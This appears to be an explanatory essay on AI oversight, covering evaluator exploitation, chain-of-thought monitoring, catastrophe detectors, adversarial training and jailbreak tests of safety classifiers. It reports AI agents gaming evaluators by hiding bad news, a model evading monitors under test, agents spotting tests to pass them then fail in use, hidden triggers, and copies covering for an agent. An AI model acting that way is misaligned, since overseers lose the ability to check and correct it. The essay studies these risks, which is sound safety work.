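Bridge inspectors could make the same mistake. If the engineer starts reading the appendix, she will catch postponed repairs hidden there, but an agent that can keep searching may move them into a footnote or a table of costs. She would have to learn that bad news can be anywhere, and the Go programs failed to learn an equivalent lesson even though their developers knew what to look for.

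### Would an agent that seeks approval search this hard?

The Go adversary's only aim was to beat one opponent, and it had unlimited practice. FAR.AI asks how many of these advantages an AI would have in various plans for making AI safe. It distinguishes the *main system*, which acts in the world, from the *helper* systems that train or check it, and gives a subjective estimate of the risk that the main system will exploit a helper:

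| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned model of human approval | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar help for overseers | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools used only to test the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

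Plans that train an agent on approval are the riskiest, whether or not the overseer has help, because the helper supplies the reward. FAR.AI notes that people can correct a helper during training, but the main system may find new mistakes in the helper faster than people can correct the old ones.

Imitative amplification gets a better rating because a model that consults copies of itself has an incentive to avoid asking them questions they would get wrong. One bad answer could introduce errors into every later answer that depends on it.

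These ratings describe training. After training, an approval-directed agent that consults a learned substitute for its overseer has nearly all the Go adversary's advantages, while one that must propose its actions to a real person has few of them. People may have weaknesses as bad as KataGo's that nobody has found because experiments on people are slow and expensive. An agent that could simulate a person accurately would face neither obstacle.

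In March 2023, researchers at FAR.AI put the chance of adequately robust systems arriving before transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) at 20%, the chance of their arriving only afterwards at 45%, and the chance of their never arriving at 35%. These were personal guesses, informed by image recognition, where a decade of work had produced only partial defences and the defended systems were usually less accurate on ordinary images. The researchers were more hopeful about safety methods that could tolerate exploitable systems.

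### How much of the agent's reasoning an overseer can see

An overseer is more likely to keep up with an agent if she can see how it arrived at a plan. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor this text for signs of deception or sabotage. This monitoring is currently the nearest practical equivalent to informed oversight, although it covers only what the model writes down.

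In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models in the documentation for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI said models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do but gives little indication of what Astra does unprompted. In OpenAI's overall tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside text about something else, and inferred that evasion may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning.

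That limit is somewhat reassuring about dangerous plans that take a lot of thought, because the model would have to write much of that thought down. It is less reassuring about a trick as simple as moving repairs to an appendix, which a capable model could think of without writing anything. Internal approval-direction is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the overseer can't rate a thought that never appears in the text.

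## Requiring robustness only against catastrophic actions

Tests of overseers so far give little hope of an evaluator that no agent can exploit. Christiano's work also includes a weaker requirement, that the evaluator be robust only against catastrophic actions. For example, an engineer who overrates a mediocre repair plan costs the town some money, but one who approves a plan under which a crowded bridge collapses causes irreversible harm. If designers can separate these kinds of mistakes, they can tolerate the minor ones and concentrate on preventing the catastrophic ones.

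Daniel Ziegler, then a researcher at Redwood Research, credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into two halves in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022). As Ziegler describes it, one half is that people often can't tell whether an action was good, and the other is avoiding catastrophes.

### When errors can be trained away

Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it matters. The definition excludes situations where an AI could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

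Under these conditions, developers don't have to foresee every difficult case. When circumstances change, the agent may act badly for a while, but developers can retrain it on what happened, and these lapses do little harm in total. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users is a rough example, since users noticed the fault within days and the company withdrew the update.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can matter, k the number of decisions the agent makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the agent to lose no more than about ρk√T in total, compared with an aligned agent. Suppose the bridge-maintenance agent makes ten decisions before each retraining. Leaving out a constant factor, the bound is:

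| Most that one decision can cost | Decisions made | Bound on total loss | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10,000 | $1 million | $100 |
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | $10 million | $10 |
| $50 million | 1,000,000 | $500 billion | $500,000 |

The average loss shrinks as the agent gains experience in the first two rows, but the bound is useless in the last row, where one decision can bring down a bridge.

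To reach this bound, Christiano compares each decision with the one an aligned agent would have made, assuming that the agent is aligned from then on. The differences add up to the total loss. If training can measure them, their sum grows no faster than √T, by a standard theorem about learning from a stream of data. The theorem covers only convex problems, in which a learner that keeps making small improvements can't get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano thinks the experiments he knows of fit a similar bound.

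The argument allows the evaluator to make only some kinds of mistakes. It assumes at first that someone can calculate how good each decision was. Christiano concedes that nobody can do this exactly, since the results of a decision may take years to appear, and he settles for an agent that does as well as an aligned one in expectation. A mistake that developers soon notice does little damage, because they can correct the evaluator and then the agent. But if the engineer never opens the appendix, the agent can keep postponing small repairs, none of which matters much alone, until after ten years the bridges are unsafe.

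Christiano similarly warns that even in a world where every large change takes thousands of days, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. Much later, one reader commented that existing techniques were good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. That seems premature for work whose faults stay hidden, because hurried raters readily accept persuasive wrong answers.

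### When one action can be ruinous

Christiano had described the other half of the problem five years earlier in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

In his model, an agent works through a series of episodes. Each one produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can show any transcript to a judge, who says whether it is catastrophic. They can include invented transcripts, so this training can begin before the agent has done anything in the world. Once the agent is at work, there is no time to ask the judge. He measures the agent's performance by the chance that it ever causes a catastrophe and the total reward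 it earns if it doesn't.

The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to cope. Christiano also assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe in every situation. A commenter pointed out that this can't be true if the judge looks only at outcomes, because a sufficiently hostile world can produce a disaster whatever the agent does. The judge would have to ask whether it was knowable that the agent's actions would cause something bad. That job is close to the one Christiano originally gave the overseer, who rated actions by their expected consequences.

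The job is still much smaller than ranking every action. Suppose the engineer scores four plans, and a separate catastrophe detector rejects any plan that it can't confirm is free of the risk of a collapse:

| Plan | True value | Engineer's score | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | Accept |
| B | 72 | 78 | Accept |
| C | 65 | 70 | Reject, although it is safe |
| D | A bridge collapses | 91 | Reject |

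If the agent went by the engineer's scores alone, it would choose D. With the detector, it chooses B and loses 8 points compared with the best plan. The town comes to little harm, even though the engineer misjudged all four plans and the detector misclassified C. The detector only has to recognise catastrophic plans, not rank A against B, and it can reject anything doubtful as long as enough good plans remain.

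But if the detector had missed D, the agent would have chosen it. Searching through many plans makes a miss more likely. Suppose the agent compares a million plans, a hundred of which would cause a collapse, and the detector has an independent 1% chance of missing each dangerous plan. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If dangerous plans look attractive because they save money, the agent may well pick one the detector missed.

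It is also unclear which actions count as catastrophic. A late inspection can be harmless on its own but dangerous if the builder's liability ends before the inspection takes place. Christiano wrote in 2021 that he could define the low-stakes half of the problem but didn't quite know how to formulate the catastrophic half.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the agent will take a million actions, and the town wants the chance of any catastrophe to stay below 1%. If each action independently has a chance p of being catastrophic, the town needs

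(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≥ 0.99,

which means that p can be at most about 0.01/1,000,000, or one in 100 million.

Random testing would take about 300 million trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent's failure rate is no higher than one in 100 million. An agent that fails at rate p gets through n trials without failing with a probability of about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If an engineer spent ten minutes on each trial, the work would take 50 million hours, or 25,000 people working for a year.

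Evan Hubinger does a related calculation in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). He assumes that every failure rate is equally likely before testing starts. After m clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next n actions is then

n / (m + n + 1).

An agent that has passed a million tests therefore has a 50% chance of failing at least once in its next million actions. Reducing this chance to 1% takes about 99 million tests without a failure. This is fewer than 300 million because Hubinger averages over all possible failure rates instead of requiring 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit.

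The amount of testing required falls sharply if people can recover from a single failure. Under the same assumptions, about 9 million clean tests are enough if only a second failure would be ruinous. Safeguards that make the first failure survivable can therefore replace a lot of testing.

All these figures assume that the tests are a fair sample of what the agent will meet in use. An agent with aims of its own might look for signs that a test is over. If it finds a reliable one, it can pass every test and then fail in use. If it can't tell tests from real use, it might fail at random, but it would have to pass all the tests before it could fail in use. Its best chance of doing both is one in four with equal numbers of tests and real actions, and about 0.12% with 300 tests for every real action.

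### Searching for failures on purpose

Since random tests would take so long, developers can search for the situations in which an agent fails. This is the idea behind *worst-case training*, or adversarial training.

Christiano begins with an ideal training procedure that nobody could run. Before each episode, the developers try the agent in every possible environment. If any transcript is catastrophic, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. He argues that a competent learner will eventually stop producing catastrophic transcripts. Even if an episode contained only twenty observations with ten possible values each, there would be 10²⁰ environments to try, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion per second.

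The practical version replaces this search with a game between the agent and an *adversary*, which can be another AI model:

1. The adversary plays the part of the world. It chooses what the agent sees, and the agent responds.
2. The catastrophe detector reads the transcript.
3. If the transcript is catastrophic, the developers train the agent on it with a reward of −1 and reward the adversary with +1. The search then begins again.
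4. If it isn't catastrophic, the adversary gets −1 and makes another attempt.
5. When the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent moves on to a real episode.

For the bridge agent, the adversary might write a scenario in which a storm cuts off the sensors on the day of a street festival. The agent takes the missing readings as a sign that nothing is wrong and leaves the bridge open to the crowd. The detector flags the transcript, and the developers train the agent to close a bridge when its sensors fail. An ordinary year of testing might never have included both the storm and the festival.

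If an adversary searches for catastrophic failures and finds none, that is reassuring only if the adversary is good at finding them. Christiano imagined a case in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The tenth would take about 17 minutes and the thirtieth about 34 years, but the thirtieth could still occur in a world far more complex than the training environment. He thought adversarial training had serious problems and couldn't work by itself, but hoped it would work in combination with other methods.

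### Failures that nobody can produce in advance

Some dangerous inputs are too hard for any adversary to produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. An agent could behave well until it sees those primes. The adversary can't test this, because it would have to find the primes to write the input. If someone publishes them, the agent will easily recognise them by multiplying them together.

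In a relaxed form of worst-case training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger develops, the adversary only has to describe an input that would make the agent fail, not produce it. For example, the adversary can't factor RSA-2048 today, but it can describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano wanted descriptions that make failures easy to find but still leave it easy enough for an agent to behave acceptably on every input that fits them. That rules out "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", since no agent could be safe on inputs that fit that description.

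Hubinger replaces this restriction with probabilities. An overseer estimates how likely the agent is to meet an input that fits the description, and how likely it is to behave unacceptably if it does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone publishes the factors while the agent is in use, and a 30% chance that the agent would then do something terrible. The risk is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and training penalises the agent accordingly. A far-fetched description matters less because the first probability is tiny.

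To estimate the second probability, the overseer has to understand the agent well enough to predict what it would do without running it on the input. Hubinger uses an amplified overseer for this, which creates another danger, because copies of an untrustworthy agent may cover for it. He suggests using an earlier version that the developers still trust, and searching the training history for the point where the bad behaviour appeared.

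Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without transparency methods, which show people what is happening inside a model. These methods would need to reveal which facts an agent relies on, what it is aiming for, and which conditions its good behaviour depends on. Later researchers have tried a related but more practical method called latent adversarial training. They disturb the activity inside the network directly, since it may be easier to set off a hidden failure that way than to find the input that causes it. This doesn't require anyone to interpret the model, but it doesn't prove that no dangerous input remains.

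### Whether the detector must itself be robust

Worst-case training rewards both the agent and the adversary for exploiting the detector's errors. The agent avoids a penalty whenever the detector passes its transcript, so training favours safe behaviour but also catastrophes that the detector misses, which can kill people. The adversary earns a reward whenever the detector flags a transcript, so it may learn to produce harmless transcripts that look catastrophic. Training on these false alarms makes the agent too cautious.

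Developers could reduce the pressure by keeping a second detector out of training and using it only to check the finished agent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates this as less risky than having a helper supply the reward. The check works best the first time, because if developers retrain until the agent passes, they are also selecting for agents that the second detector wrongly passes.

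Christiano accepted in 2016 that a powerful agent might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a person, so he wanted an amplified overseer to judge the agent instead, along with a solution to informed oversight. The overseer would still have to outperform the agent, but only at judging whether an action is catastrophic, rather than at every comparison between plans.

Hubinger relies more on the detector's uncertainty. The detector can start out uncertain and reject an agent until the agent is transparent enough for the detector to be confident that it would notice a problem. An agent therefore gains nothing by confusing the detector. It has to make the detector confident and wrong, which should be harder. But safe agents have to meet the same standard. Hubinger's most demanding condition is that training can find an agent that is both capable and able to show that it is safe.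 If training can't find one, the detector rejects every agent, and the developers have to lower the standard or give up.

The choice of what to detect also matters. Following Christiano, Hubinger asks for "acceptable" behaviour, which allows honest mistakes and even doing nothing useful. This standard is meant to add little to the difficulty of the agent's main task. One commenter on Christiano's 2016 essay doubted that explicit training against catastrophes was necessary, since an agent that lets people correct it would know enough to avoid them even if it weren't very capable. This is plausible for obvious disasters, such as a car speeding towards a pedestrian, but less convincing for disasters the agent doesn't foresee.

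So the detector does need to be robust against the agent's search for catastrophic plans that the detector will pass, or robust enough for that particular agent, as Shah argued about evaluators in general. But its designers can make it more cautious by letting it reject more plans, an option that isn't available for an evaluator of all plans. Whether this is practical depends on how many good plans the detector still passes.

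### Filtering injuries out of stories

An early test of this trade-off used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, a project Christiano had suggested, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model read three sentences of a story and write the next one, which was not allowed to describe an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that a proposed sentence contained an injury, and the system discarded the sentence if that probability was too high. Both models were small by current standards. The writer had 2.7 billion parameters and the classifier had 304 million.

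The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 examples that people had labelled. They then attacked it in three ways and retrained it on what they found:

- Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier failed to notice.
- GPT-3 rephrased those examples, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
- Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate.

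Finding a new failure became about twice as hard. Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes.

The final system discarded any sentence to which the classifier gave an injury score above 0.18%. This threw out about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but surprisingly, readers liked the remaining ones almost exactly as much as unfiltered ones. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to this strict threshold and say that other tasks may not allow one. A storyteller can easily write another sentence, but losing a repair plan to a false alarm would be a serious problem for an engineer who has only three workable ones.

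The system still fell far short of the standard needed to prevent a real catastrophe. The researchers collected 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two, so the test couldn't show whether the deliberate attacks had made ordinary failures rarer. Two misses in about 100,000 examples is one in 50,000, which is 2,000 times the rate of one in 100 million in the earlier calculation.

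The failures that contractors found after training tended to be less blatant, often implying an injury instead of describing it. But contractors generally favoured borderline cases. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, using different rules of thumb, they could still get direct injuries past it.

The team later viewed the work less favourably. They had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and concluded that they had fallen well short. In discussion of the project, one member said that future work should concentrate on methods that can find even extremely rare errors.

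### Filtering dangerous information out of chats

The nearest thing to a catastrophe detector in large-scale use is a filter meant to keep chat assistants from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built one. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and what isn't, and a language model used it to generate training examples. When the developers learn of a new danger, they can revise the rules and generate new examples. One classifier screened users' messages, and another could stop an answer while the assistant was still writing it.

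The researchers were mainly concerned about *universal jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training can't tell which answers are wrong, so they would need reliable help with nearly every step. One leaked answer is therefore not yet a catastrophe. This makes the task easier than Christiano's, where even one failure is too many, and closer to Hubinger's case where people can survive the first failure.

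For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. No tester got more than six answers with a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's.

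The prototype achieved this partly by refusing too many harmless requests. A revised version blocked more than 95% of attacks that weren't used in its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation. The revised version's success rate comes from automated tests, which are weaker evidence than tests against people who adapt their attacks. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, someone found a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty programme for this first generation of classifiers.

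*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further weaknesses and a redesign. The researchers replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads an answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save compute, they then added a first classifier that needs less of it and passes about a tenth of the traffic on to a more accurate one. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions past each version. The researchers counted a serious weakness whenever one strategy got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

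| Version | Queries by testers | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap classifier, then an accurate one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The later versions look about twice as robust, but the counts are small, and the researchers changed the questions and payments for the last version. These rates also come from people trying to cause failures, so they can't be compared with a failure rate in ordinary use.

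The final system adds *probes*, simple formulas that read the assistant's internal activity for signs of harmful content. They add almost no compute because the assistant already produces that activity. They also seem to detect different signals than the separate classifiers do, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Hubinger wanted transparency that would explain a model's goals. A probe offers much less, but it gives the detector some access to the internal activity of the model it monitors.

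The probes and other changes cut the system's compute to less than a fortieth of what the single classifier for whole exchanges used. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to compute. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a strategy that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give, and testers found serious weaknesses at a lower rate than in any earlier version.

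Cunningham and colleagues don't claim the system is unbreakable. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers and no probes, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Seventeen hundred hours of human effort is also very little compared with what a program can do, as the attack on KataGo showed.

An approval-directed agent would test such a detector differently from the people who attack Claude's classifiers. Those people are outside the system, and the assistant has no evident interest in helping them. If the agent were the adversary, it might know much more about the detector and could perhaps try its ideas on a copy. The detector's task would also be harder, because it would have to work out what a plan will do in order to recognise the bridge plan that ends in a collapse, whereas a classifier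 can recognise instructions for making a weapon mostly by understanding what a text is about.
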